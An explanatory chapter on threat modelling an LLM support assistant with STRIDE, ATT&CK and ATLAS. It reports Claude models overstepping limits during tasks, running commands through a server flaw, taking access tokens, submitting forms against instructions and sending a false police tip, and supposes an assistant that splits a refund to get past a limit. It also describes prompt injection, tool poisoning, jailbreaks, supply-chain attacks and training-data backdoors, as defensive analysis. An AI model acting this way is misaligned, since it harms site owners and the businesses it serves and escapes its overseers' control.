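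Those tool descriptions are therefore also written by outsiders, and they sit beside the retailer's own instructions. Suppose the retailer connects a courier's server so that customers can track parcels. The diagram gains the courier as an external entity and one data flow, which together add five cells to the STRIDE table. The threat of the courier describing its own tool misleadingly belongs in the orchestrator's existing tampering cell, with the other injections, so a team that worked only through the new cells would miss it.

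MITRE ATLAS has separate entries for poisoning a tool and for using a poisoned one. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* (AML.T0110) covers changes to a harmless tool that an agent already uses, such as a new description, hidden logic or redirected output. MITRE treats this as a persistence technique because the tool keeps influencing the agent after the attacker has gone. *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0011.002) covers a victim invoking a poisoned tool, which may have arrived with installed software or through a connection to a remote server.

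In the best-known incident, a server for the email-sending service Postmark began copying its users' emails to an attacker in September 2025. PromptRiskDB lists the case under exfiltration. Earlier versions had worked normally, so a review at installation would have found nothing. In February 2026, according to Help Net Security, VirusTotal found add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw that posed as legitimate automation packages but contained backdoors and password stealers.

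The retailer can write its own description of the courier's tool instead of using the one the server supplies. It can accept only a fixed set of replies, such as "in transit" or "delivered", which leaves no room for instructions. For software it installs, it can fix the version and review each update before installing it. It cannot do that for a remote server, whose owner can change the code at any time without changing the description. The safest course with a remote server is to send so little data that a dishonest owner gains nothing useful. For example, a courier learns little from the tracking number of a parcel it already has.

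### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain models an attack as a series of stages, any of which the defender might interrupt. Schneier and colleagues propose one for what they call promptware, meaning prompts that behave like malicious software. Six of its seven stages have the same names as ATT&CK tactics, but the meanings differ.

| Stage | What happens | Nearest ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | Injected text enters the prompt | Initial Access |
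| Privilege Escalation | A jailbreak leads the model to do what its training or instructions forbid | None |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text has the model work out what data and tools it can reach | Discovery |
| Persistence | The text stays in a searchable document or in the assistant's memory | Persistence |
| Command and Control | The model repeatedly fetches new instructions from the attacker | Command and Control |
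| Lateral Movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | Lateral Movement |
| Actions on Objective | The attacker steals data, takes money or runs code | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact |

Privilege escalation is the term whose meaning differs most between ATT&CK and the paper. In ATT&CK it means gaining permissions on a system, whereas the paper uses it for getting the model to do something it can already do but would normally refuse. The refund attack may not need a jailbreak, because issuing refunds is part of the assistant's job. Someone using the paper's definition could therefore conclude that the attack involves no escalation, even though it lets a supplier spend the retailer's money.

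The paper covers 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Schneier and colleagues call them prominent but give no criteria for choosing them. They also give conflicting totals for those that reached four or more stages, at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction. Their breakdown by period and their list of incidents both give 22. Fifteen is the total for 2025 and 2026 alone, so the introduction probably omits the seven from 2024. No incident went beyond five stages.

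| Period | Incidents | Four or more stages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 71% |

Schneier and colleagues read this as steady growth in what the attacks can do. An upward trend is plausible, since assistants gained tools and memory over the same years, but the figures are weak evidence for it because only three incidents come from 2023 and the selection may favour elaborate recent work. Most of the incidents are researchers' demonstrations. The first case of real financial loss in the paper involved Freysa, an AI agent that guarded a cryptocurrency prize in a public contest until a player tricked it into transferring $47,000.

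The stage count also depends on what qualifies as persistence. An email or document stored until a search retrieves it qualifies, which brings EchoLeak to four stages. By the same rule, the refund attack without a jailbreak has three stages (initial access, persistence and actions on objective). It still costs the retailer money, so the number of stages is a poor guide to severity.

The paper is more useful for showing how the stages depend on each other, which a list of ATT&CK tactics does not show. Command and control through prompts needs both a lasting foothold and an application that fetches untrusted content from the internet. Only two of the 36 incidents reached this stage. The support assistant does not browse the web, so the retailer can rule this stage out for now and reconsider if anyone proposes a browsing tool. But the kill chain has no stage for Credential Access or Defense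 Impairment, so it cannot replace the ATT&CK table.

The paper also reviews defences for each stage and finds none for reconnaissance, three each for command and control and lateral movement, and seven for actions on objective. Most controls on tools belong to the last group.

### Four controls on the refund tool

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own permissions | Access to other customers' orders and data | Misuse of the current customer's order | Every component must carry and check a verified identity |
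| Narrow tools | Requests outside one specific task | A wrong request within that task | More tools to build and maintain |
| Limits on amounts and destinations | Large losses, and payments to strangers | Small refunds to an accomplice's card | Unusual but genuine refunds go to staff |
| Approval by a person | Requests that look wrong to the approver | Requests that look right | Staff time and delay |

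The first control addresses the confused deputy problem. The gateway issues a short-lived token for the logged-in customer, the orchestrator passes it on, and the tool service checks that the order belongs to that customer. ATLAS has a mitigation of this kind, AI Agent Tools Permissions Configuration (AML.M0028). In PromptRiskDB's description, a tool inherits access controls from "the user or the AI Agent" invoking it. But if the tool inherits them from an agent that has one account for everybody, the confused deputy problem remains.

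A user's permissions can also be too broad for an agent. In ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’*, Zeki Turedi of the security company CrowdStrike complains that organisations give agents the full privileges of the human user. A supervisor at the retailer may be allowed to refund any order and export the customer list. If the supervisor asks about kettles, a planted instruction should not be able to make the assistant do either.

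The retailer could deal with that by replacing the tool that takes an order number and an amount with a narrower one that refunds a single faulty item. The model supplies the item, and the tool service looks up the price and payment card and checks for a return or fault report. An injection could no longer set the refund amount, and the accomplices who only asked about descaling would get no refund. The orchestrator can also withhold the tool until the customer has opened a refund claim on an ordinary web form. Schneier and colleagues rate this kind of step-by-step restriction as hard to deploy, with moderate upkeep and some loss of flexibility. Their ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements, and a retailer with one tool should find the restriction much easier to deploy than a company with fifty.

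The tool service can enforce limits in a few lines of code. Refunds go only to the original card, no refund exceeds £50 without further checks, and no order is refunded more than its price. With six successful injections a day, the daily loss could not exceed £300. Limits on the number of calls also contain malfunctions, such as the one Help Net Security reported in which an accounting agent made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour with no attacker involved. A daily limit on total refunds has the same drawback as the cap on total spending.

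Approval works only if the approver has a reason to refuse. Many assistants ask the user to confirm an action, but a customer will confirm a refund they aren't owed. A member of staff has to decide instead. Checking 200 refunds a day at two minutes each takes nearly seven hours of staff time, but if only a tenth exceed the £50 limit, checking just those takes 40 minutes.

The approver also needs accurate information. Zenity Labs describes an ATLAS case study in which an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot for a supplier's bank details and an attacker's injected text makes it return fraudulent ones. A person could review that payment carefully and still send it to the attacker. The retailer's approval screen should take the order, price and card from the retailer's own database and leave out the model's explanation, or at least label it as unverified.

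Approval must come before the action has any effect. Schneier and colleagues note that in a January 2026 demonstration against Notion AI, a writing assistant, the software saved the model's edits before the user approved them, which was enough to leak data. The refund tool service should hold each request until it receives approval for that exact order and amount, and discard the approval if either changes.

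## Serving software, model weights and suppliers

A few lines of code enforce the refund tool's £50 limit, which holds only while an attacker cannot change that code or the machine it runs on. That code depends on an operating system, a web framework and dozens of packages by developers the retailer does not know. Most of an LLM backend is ordinary software like this and has the usual software flaws.

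One flaw in the model gateway LiteLLM let users with read-only access take over the gateway, and another let any user redirect its requests to an outside server and collect the keys they contained. The security company Check Point says in ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* that both belong to well-understood classes of error that businesses have faced for years.

### What a model server does

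At start-up, the model server copies the weights from storage into GPU memory. It handles requests in batches because a GPU must reread the weights for every token it generates, and one read can serve many customers at once.

The server also caches the intermediate results that the model computes for each token in a prompt, so it can reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. The retailer's standing instructions fill the first 1,500 tokens of a typical 4,000-token prompt, so the server avoids recomputing results for more than a third of the tokens each time.

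STRIDE per element gives the model server six cells and the weights store three.

| Threat | Model server | Weights store |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Another program answers in its place and sends the orchestrator invented refund requests | No cell: an impostor's file belongs under the model publisher |
| Tampering | An intruder alters the server's code or settings | Someone swaps the weights for a different file |
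| Repudiation | Nobody can show which weights produced an answer | No cell |
| Information disclosure | One customer learns what another has asked | Someone copies the weights |
| Denial of service | A malformed request crashes the server | Someone deletes the file, and the server cannot restart |
| Elevation of privilege | A crafted request or file makes the server run an attacker's code | No cell |

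Repudiation has the cheapest remedy, which is to log a hash of the weights each time the server loads them.

Threats to serving software can also combine. *LLM security*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, describes a 2026 flaw in vLLM, a popular model server, that disclosed a memory address. The leak does little harm alone, but an attacker could chain it with a bug in the JPEG 2000 decoder to run code on the server. The retailer would be exposed if it passed customers' photographs to an unpatched vLLM server.

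### Flaws that attackers have used

Attackers use only a small fraction of known software flaws. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, maintains the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV), a list of flaws with evidence of real attacks. Vectra AI counted 1,675 entries on 25 August 2026, ten of them in LLM components.

| Component | What it does | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Lets people build agents with little code | 6 |
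| LiteLLM | Routes requests to models | 2 |
| Ray | Spreads computing work across machines | 1 |
| MLflow | Manages machine-learning projects | 1 |

ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one of the Langflow flaws, which let attackers run code on the server without logging in. Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (2026) reports that the MLflow flaw also needed no login and let attackers send requests from the victim's server.

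The count of ten was out of date eight days later. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added flaws in LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette on 2 September. That brings the count to at least eleven, or thirteen if it includes Kestra, a general workflow tool, and Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses.

A flaw's absence from KEV is weak evidence that nobody exploits it. In August, KEV did not list one of the best-known problems in Ray, although MITRE has recorded a campaign, ShadowRay, that exploited it. Ray's maker disputes that the problem is a flaw, because it intends the software only for strictly controlled networks. The retailer should first patch the flaws that KEV lists, then check whether outsiders can reach anything else it runs.

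### From an exposed gateway to stolen keys

Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway that was reachable from the internet. Microsoft is confident that the attacker got in through the gateway, and considers the evidence consistent with the attacker combining two flaws. One flaw, in a function for testing connections to tool servers, let a logged-in user run commands. The other, in Starlette, could let an attacker bypass the login.

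The CVSS formula shows why the combination matters. NIST scores the first flaw 8.8, which is the result for an attack over the network that needs an ordinary account and causes a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the second flaw removes the need for an account, only one factor changes:

```
Impact = 6.42 × [1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44] = 5.87

With an account:
  5.87 + 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 8.71, rounded up to 8.8
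Without an account:
  5.87 + 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 9.76, rounded up to 9.8
```

A team that scored the flaws separately might have put off the LiteLLM patch on the grounds that only trusted staff had accounts.

The techniques below come from Microsoft's own mapping, with STRIDE letters added.

| What the attacker did | STRIDE | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands through the exposed gateway | E | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190); Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) |
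| Read model keys and the database login from the gateway's settings | I | Unsecured Credentials: Credentials in Files (T1552.001) |
| Installed a program named after a system service | S | Masquerading (T1036.005) |
| Prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency | D | Resource Hijacking (T1496) |
| Used the database login to copy more keys | S, I | Credentials in Files again |
| Added a login key and scheduled tasks, to be able to return | T | SSH Authorized Keys (T1098.004); Cron (T1053.003) |

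Every step would have worked against a server with no language model behind it, so ATT&CK can describe the whole path without ATLAS. Microsoft maps the disguised program to Defense Evasion, a retired tactic, but the program now fits under Stealth. An analyst might also add Valid Accounts for the database login.

The attacker's program tried three tools to send the keys out, in case one was missing or blocked. Removing one tool would therefore not have stopped the program from sending the keys, but a firewall that let the gateway contact only its model providers would probably have blocked all three. Microsoft recommends such a rule and an alert for any gateway that starts a command shell. The retailer can apply both to its model server, which does not need to start a shell or contact the internet.

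In a second case, the attacker broke into RAGFlow, a retrieval platform, and planted code that copied each provider key as someone entered it. The code reloaded whenever the service restarted. A victim who replaced the stolen keys before cleaning the server would have given the attacker the new ones.

### Model files that run code

A weights file only needs to contain numbers and their labels, but many use pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which the loader carries out. One of these instructions can call a function that starts another program, so an attacker's code can run with the model server's permissions before the model has processed any prompts. ATLAS lists this technique as Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000).

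Vectra AI recommends safetensors, a safer format that holds a table of names, sizes and positions, followed by the model's weights. It contains no instructions for the loader to run. The retailer should accept only this format and refuse any model that needs the publisher's own Python code to load, since running that code would reintroduce the danger.

Scanners inspect pickle files for dangerous instructions before anyone loads them. A scanner can miss these instructions when it parses a file differently from the loader. In February 2025, researchers found two malicious models on a public hub. Their makers had evaded the scanner by using an unusual compression format. Over the next few weeks, four bypasses of one popular scanner became public. In one, a damaged header crashed the scanner but did not stop the loader.

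Vectra AI also reports the results of *ShadowPickle*, a July 2026 paper whose attacks evaded ten scanners and four model hubs. The strongest variant had a 63% evasion rate across scanners. Adding a second scanner probably helps less than that figure suggests, because both scanners inspect the file without loading it and may miss the same attacks. Scanning is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and catches careless attackers, but the retailer should open any pickle file it has to use on an isolated machine with no credentials.

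Datasets can be dangerous too. In July 2026, a model hub disclosed that a malicious dataset had run code on one of its processing machines. The intruder then collected cloud credentials and reached several internal clusters over a weekend.

A digital signature reveals an impostor posing as the publisher, and any change to the file on flow 8 or in the weights store. The publisher computes the signature from the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since. The server should check the signature every time it starts, because an intruder might swap the file months after the download. A valid signature does not show that the file was harmless when the publisher signed it.

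### A malicious release from the official source

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's release system published a version that stole its users' credentials. According to the company's account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), someone had accidentally included a master key in a public code repository on 27 May. Staff quickly noticed, removed the key and listed it for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

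On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter an experimental system for running AI agents. The system held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, although a token limited to a few repositories would have been enough. With the owner's access, the attacker stole tokens from two engineers. The attacker tried to change the release process through ordinary review but could not get approval. The attacker then used the owner's access to switch the restriction off.

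LiteLLM releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. The same week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could release a version. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The attack on LiteLLM used a long series of familiar techniques, such as Unsecured Credentials and Valid Accounts, but for LiteLLM's users it was a single step, Supply Chain Compromise (T1195), which ATT&CK lists under Initial Access. ATLAS has a counterpart, AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010), that also covers models and datasets.

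Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year, users urged* (2026) reports that the compromised package was available for 104 minutes on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. The malicious code ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. LiteLLM has about 23 million downloads a week, which averages about 240,000 every 104 minutes. The number of victims was surely much lower, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and many request an older version. But an earlier attack, in March, had exposed data from nearly 2,500 organisations.

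Pinning packages would have helped, but checking signatures would not, since the official pipeline built and signed the malicious version. A retailer that pins its packages records the exact version and hash of each one it has tested, and its build system rejects anything else. For more than two hours, companies whose systems pulled the image labelled "latest", or even "main-stable", automatically received the malicious build.

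Pinning postpones the decision about when to upgrade. Waiting a week before installing a new release would have avoided this one, partly because other people installed it first and found the problem. But CISA gave federal agencies only three days to fix the Ray flaw in KEV. The retailer could wait a week before installing routine releases, but install security fixes as soon as it has tested them on a machine without real credentials.

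Anyone who installed the malicious version also had to replace every credential on the machine, because upgrading removed the program but could not recover the data it had already sent.

### Stolen weights and shared caches

A thief who copies the support assistant's weights gains little, because the publisher offers the same file to everyone. The theft would matter more if the retailer had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on its own support chats. Models can reproduce text from their training data, so a thief could query a private copy for customers' details without leaving a trace in the retailer's logs.

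Model weights are large, which makes them slower to steal. A model with 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer that in eight minutes. If the retailer limited the model server's outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take more than 13 hours, leaving time to respond to an alert. Customers would notice no difference, because answers are only a few kilobytes of text.

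Attackers can also learn about a model's weights by querying it, which ATLAS calls Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002). In 2024, a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models through the public interface, for less than $20. One layer is a small part of a model, so copying the weights file remains the greater danger for a company whose weights are valuable.

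The prompt cache can leak information through timing. The server replies sooner when it has already processed the beginning of a prompt, so an attacker who sends a guessed prompt and gets an unusually quick reply may infer that another customer recently sent the same words. In 2025, a Stanford team led by Chenchen Gu timed the replies of commercial services and detected caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI.

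In the support assistant, a customer's saved notes come straight after the standing instructions. Customers with different notes therefore have different prompts from that point on, so neither can test guesses about the other's message. New customers have no notes, so an attacker with a new account could try to guess how other new customers' messages begin. The retailer can prevent this by sharing the cache only for the standing instructions and caching the rest separately for each account. This barely slows the assistant, because different customers' prompts rarely begin with anything else in common.

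### Poisoned training data

A publisher can unknowingly sign a dangerous model. Publishers train their models largely on text from the public web, where an attacker can plant documents. These documents may create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model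 to produce gibberish after the trigger.

They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents were a tiny part of the data:

```
250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens
420,000 / 260 billion        = 0.00016%
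```

The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. One taught a model to switch from English to German, and the other fine-tuned finished models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. For Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The study does not show that 250 web pages could make the support assistant issue refunds. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a well-formed refund request might take more examples to teach. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Earlier research on that question is inconclusive, and in their German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model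 they tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than many current models.

The retailer still cannot rule out a backdoor by reviewing its design. The diagram starts with the publisher's finished file, and any poisoning would have happened earlier. STRIDE per element has no obvious cell for this kind of poisoning, because the publisher is genuine and nobody altered the file on its way to the model server. The retailer can read the weights as numbers, but no inspection method can reliably show that they contain no backdoor.

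Testing can also miss a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally without its trigger, so tests with ordinary questions would find nothing. If the trigger were three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, trying all 125 trillion possibilities at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years.

The retailer can ask model publishers how they filter their data and look for backdoors, and prefer those that give detailed answers. The refund tool service also restricts what a backdoor could achieve, because it enforces its limits whatever the reason for a request. The retailer has most control over any fine-tuning it does itself. Customers write the support chats, so an attacker could plant examples in them over several months. The retailer should have someone review the chats before using them for training.

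## Where the two frameworks fit language models badly

The support assistant can cost the retailer money even when nobody has attacked it. The model may invent a returns deadline, or answer the same question correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon. STRIDE dates from a time when most software did the same thing each time it ran, and ATT&CK records what intruders do, so neither has an obvious place for these failures.

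### Answers that vary between runs

A reviewer can find out with one test whether the refund tool service accepts a request without a credential, because the result will stay the same unless someone changes the service's code or settings. A model generates text partly at random, so it may ignore a planted instruction in one test and follow it in the next, even when the prompt is identical. The reviewer therefore has to repeat the test and measure how often the model follows the instruction.

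Small tests estimate such rates badly. Suppose a planted instruction works one time in five. The chance that a tester sees no success in *n* attempts is:

```
P = 0.8^n

n = 1:   80%
n = 3:   51%
n = 14:   4%
```

A tester who stops after three attempts is slightly more likely to miss the problem than to find it.

Teams using STRIDE per element tend to mark each cell yes or no. For threats involving the model, they should also record how many attempts the tester made, how many succeeded, and which model version and settings were in use. They should be careful about marking these threats "fixed", because new standing instructions may only cut the success rate from one in five to one in fifty, whereas a patch to the tool service can close a flaw completely. ATT&CK doesn't help with estimating the rate, because it records that attackers have used a technique but not how often they tried it and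 failed.

### Harmful answers that break no access rule

A language model can give dangerous advice without violating any of STRIDE's six security properties. Suppose a customer asks why her kettle has stopped heating, and the assistant tells her to open the base while it is plugged in. The advice could kill her, but she was entitled to ask, the model was supposed to answer, and nobody impersonated anyone, changed any data or read anything private.

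Even if an analyst stretches integrity to include the truth of the answers, a tampering entry normally names someone who changed something, and here nobody has changed the warranty sheet, the weights or the prompt. Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat includes accidents, so it covers the dangerous advice, but none of their six categories covers it.

ATT&CK has no technique to record when nobody has broken in. ATLAS comes closer, with entries for jailbreaking a model (AML.T0054) and for harm outside the system (AML.T0048), but both describe an attacker's actions.

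Many false answers do harm only if someone relies on them. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that he has 60 days to return a toaster, when the policy allows 30. If he checks the policy page, the mistake does no harm. If he sends the toaster back after 45 days, the retailer has to refuse the return or honour the 60 days, and the law may not let it refuse. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

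The retailer has to ask how often the assistant is wrong and how many customers act on its answers. Ordinary code can help with the second problem by taking the return deadline from the order record and displaying it in the chat window beside the model's answer, so customers can rely on the record instead.

### Harm with no attacker

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that Claude models showed without any outsider asking for it. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to evade limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, and much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in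 July and September.

The university case shows how an ordinary task can turn into something that looks like a break-in. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview hit an error while using a university's public analysis tool. The model found a script on the server that returned any file requested, and used it to get the script's own code. That code had a flaw that let the model run commands on the server, which it did to finish its calculations.

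Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that when the model cannot finish a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is unrelated to ATT&CK's Persistence tactic. The table below classifies five of the cases by what the model did, regardless of why.

| What the model did | STRIDE | Closest ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands through the flaw in the university's script | Elevation of privilege | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) |
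| Took access tokens from a property map's settings file and queried the map's server without paying | Elevation of privilege | Unsecured Credentials (T1552) |
| Submitted a form several times, despite an instruction to stop before the last step | Elevation of privilege: the task required only filling in the form | None |
| Sent the police a false tip about a homicide | Spoofing: the text posed as a witness's | None |
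| Used URL shorteners to get past a length limit | Elevation of privilege | None |

STRIDE works fairly well here because a reviewer can check whether a component can do more than its task requires without considering anyone's motive. A model that only has to fill in a form should not be able to submit it. Permission to submit is a problem whether an attacker exploits it or the model submits the form by mistake, as in the third case, where it acted as if another confirmation page would follow.

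ATT&CK has names for some of the actions, but it groups every technique by the attacker's goal, and Claude was trying to complete a calculation. An investigator who treated the commands as the start of an intrusion would look for a foothold and stolen data, and would probably find neither.

How badly ATT&CK fits also depends on whose threat model it is. For the university, Claude was an outside party running commands without permission, and a detection rule for T1190 would be as useful against it as against a criminal. The White House took a similar view of the cases involving government websites, calling them "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of systems, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. But for Anthropic, the program that misbehaved was its own, and a catalogue of adversaries gives a company little reason to examine the ordinary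 work of its own software.

The police tip went unnoticed for 72 days, from 18 July to 28 September. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the department's crime centre.

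The threat sentence needs a small change to cover such cases. It normally begins with an attacker, but it can begin with a condition instead:

> When the tool service refuses an £80 refund, the assistant requests two refunds of £40, so the customer receives money that no staff member approved.

This could happen to the retailer if its refund tool still accepts an amount from the model. Each request is below the £50 limit, and together they don't exceed the price of the order. The retailer can fix this by applying the limit to the total refunded on an order. A reviewer who thought only about thieves might find the same gap, but would be less likely to notice that a helpful assistant could accidentally bypass the limit every day.

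According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic found that many of its cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. The retailer can test for this by making the refund tool return an error in 100 trial conversations and counting how often the assistant tries another route. The retailer should also give the assistant an acceptable way to stop, such as handing the conversation to staff.

Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this behaviour. Its new blocking tools stopped every reported case in a test, but that is weak evidence that they would stop cases nobody has found yet. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is also removing or repairing training environments that reward models for getting around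 tool restrictions. If such training contributed to the behaviour, any model the retailer downloads could have a similar problem, and the data flow diagram would not show it.

### STRIDE-AI: new meanings for the letters

In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) keep the six STRIDE letters but redefine them for AI systems. They argue that established threat modelling looks for flaws in software with predictable outputs, whereas secure code can still run a model trained on poisoned data. The new definitions explicitly cover jailbreaks and poisoning, but a team that used only these definitions would lose much of what the old ones covered.

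| STRIDE threat | Meaning in STRIDE-AI | Threat to the support assistant that the new meaning omits |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating a trusted model to collect users' prompts | A thief logs in to a customer's account |
| Tampering | Poisoning data or a model | Someone changes a refund amount in transit |
| Repudiation | Losing the ability to trace an output to its source | A customer denies having asked for a refund |
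| Information disclosure | Recovering training data by querying the model | Someone copies the log store |
| Denial of service | Exhausting computing resources | Someone deletes the weights file |
| Elevation of privilege | Bypassing the model's alignment, the training and rules meant to keep its behaviour acceptable | An intruder becomes an administrator of the gateway |

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz write that tampering with AI "extends beyond code modification", so they may intend the new meanings as additions. In that case, each STRIDE letter has two meanings, and a team has to state which one it has checked. Otherwise, someone could mark elevation of privilege as addressed because the model refuses harmful requests, even though the orchestrator's account can still refund any order.

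Alignment bypass does give harmful output a category when someone has provoked it. It doesn't cover the false returns deadline, because nobody bypassed anything.

The scoring method also focuses on attackers. It multiplies likelihood by impact, but bases likelihood on the skill and equipment an attack requires. An attack that anyone can perform with automated tools scores 5 for likelihood, while one that needs significant resources and has no public tools scores 1. That scale has no sensible score for a mistake the model makes without an attacker's involvement. The retailer would do better to estimate the likelihood of such mistakes from the error rate in test conversations.

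### PHANTOM-B: eight prompts beside STRIDE

*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) keeps STRIDE unchanged and adds eight prompts for the parts of a system that involve a language model. The table phrases each prompt as a question about the support assistant and marks where STRIDE would cover the same concern.

| Prompt | A question for the retailer | Overlap with STRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Whose text can enter a conversation that may lead to a refund? | Tampering |
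| Hallucination | What happens if the assistant invents a returns deadline? | None |
| Anthropomorphization (treating the model as a person) | Which rules depend on the model behaving like a conscientious employee? | None |
| Non-explainability | Could staff explain to a customer why the assistant refused her claim? | Repudiation, in part |
| Training issues | How did the publisher choose and check its data? | Tampering, but outside the diagram |
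| Over-reliance | Which of the model's outputs take effect with nobody checking them? | Elevation of privilege, in part |
| Missing security engineering | Has the team done its ordinary STRIDE analysis? | All six threats |
| Biases | Does the assistant refuse more claims from people who write poor English? | None |

Shostack calls the STRIDE letters prompts rather than categories because a team may find a real threat that is hard to classify. When the letters are used as prompts, the team doesn't have to agree on which one fits prompt injection, and a threat that comes up under two letters still needs only one entry.

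The prompt about treating the model as a person is the least familiar, and the repeated form submissions are a good example. Anyone who pictures Claude Haiku 4.5 as a disobedient employee would respond with a firmer instruction. The model had apparently misidentified the last page, so a better response is to remove its ability to submit. Shostack wonders whether telling a model not to do something might make it more likely to do it. He offers no evidence, but a team can test this on its own assistant.

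Shostack also warns against asking a model to explain its own decision, because it will generate a plausible account whether or not that account is accurate. If the retailer has to justify refusing a refund, code should make the decision by applying written rules to the order, and the model should only phrase the result.

Shostack argues in *Why PHANTOM-B?* that catalogues such as ATLAS aim for thoroughness, and that a team under pressure to ship may never finish reading them. He says a team can apply the shorter PHANTOM-B to any deployment in under an hour. He also objects to relying on general vulnerability lists such as OWASP's, because they can't show a team how its own design will fail.

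PHANTOM-B's brevity has drawbacks. It deliberately includes no defences, so a team that uses it to find a problem must look elsewhere for a control. It is meant for organisations that use models, not those that train them. It also has no prompt aimed directly at a model that works around a restriction. Over-reliance comes closest, because it leads the team to ask what the model can do without supervision, but a hurried team could answer that without considering what happens when a tool rejects a request.

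### One analysis for three kinds of threat

In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi apply STRIDE's original categories to conventional, adversarial and conversational threats together, to catch campaigns that combine the three. Adversarial threats are attacks on the model itself, such as extracting it, while conversational threats arrive through the text it processes.

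In one STRIDE analysis, the model is drawn as a process instead of a data store, because STRIDE does not apply spoofing or elevation of privilege to data stores. Prompt injection was found there in two places, the flow from the user to the web application and the model itself. Security staff could filter the text in that flow, and data scientists could fine-tune the model. The two groups often work separately, so a shared analysis can show each of them what the other is relying on.

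The diagram has five entities, 33 flows, seven processes and four data stores. Under the study's rules, these produce 167 combinations of element and threat. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe only one element of each type, or 15 combinations, for lack of space. The paper therefore demonstrates a method in detail but gives little idea of how much work a full analysis would take or how many threats it would find.

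Nagaraja and Bahsi's assumptions exclude most of the cases that the frameworks fit badly. They leave over-reliance out of scope and assume that the model's outputs are trustworthy, although they draw a trust boundary around the model and distrust the data that crosses it. In their scheme, dangerous medical advice counts as a threat if an attacker's text caused it, but not if the model made the same mistake without an attack, even though the danger to the patient is the same.

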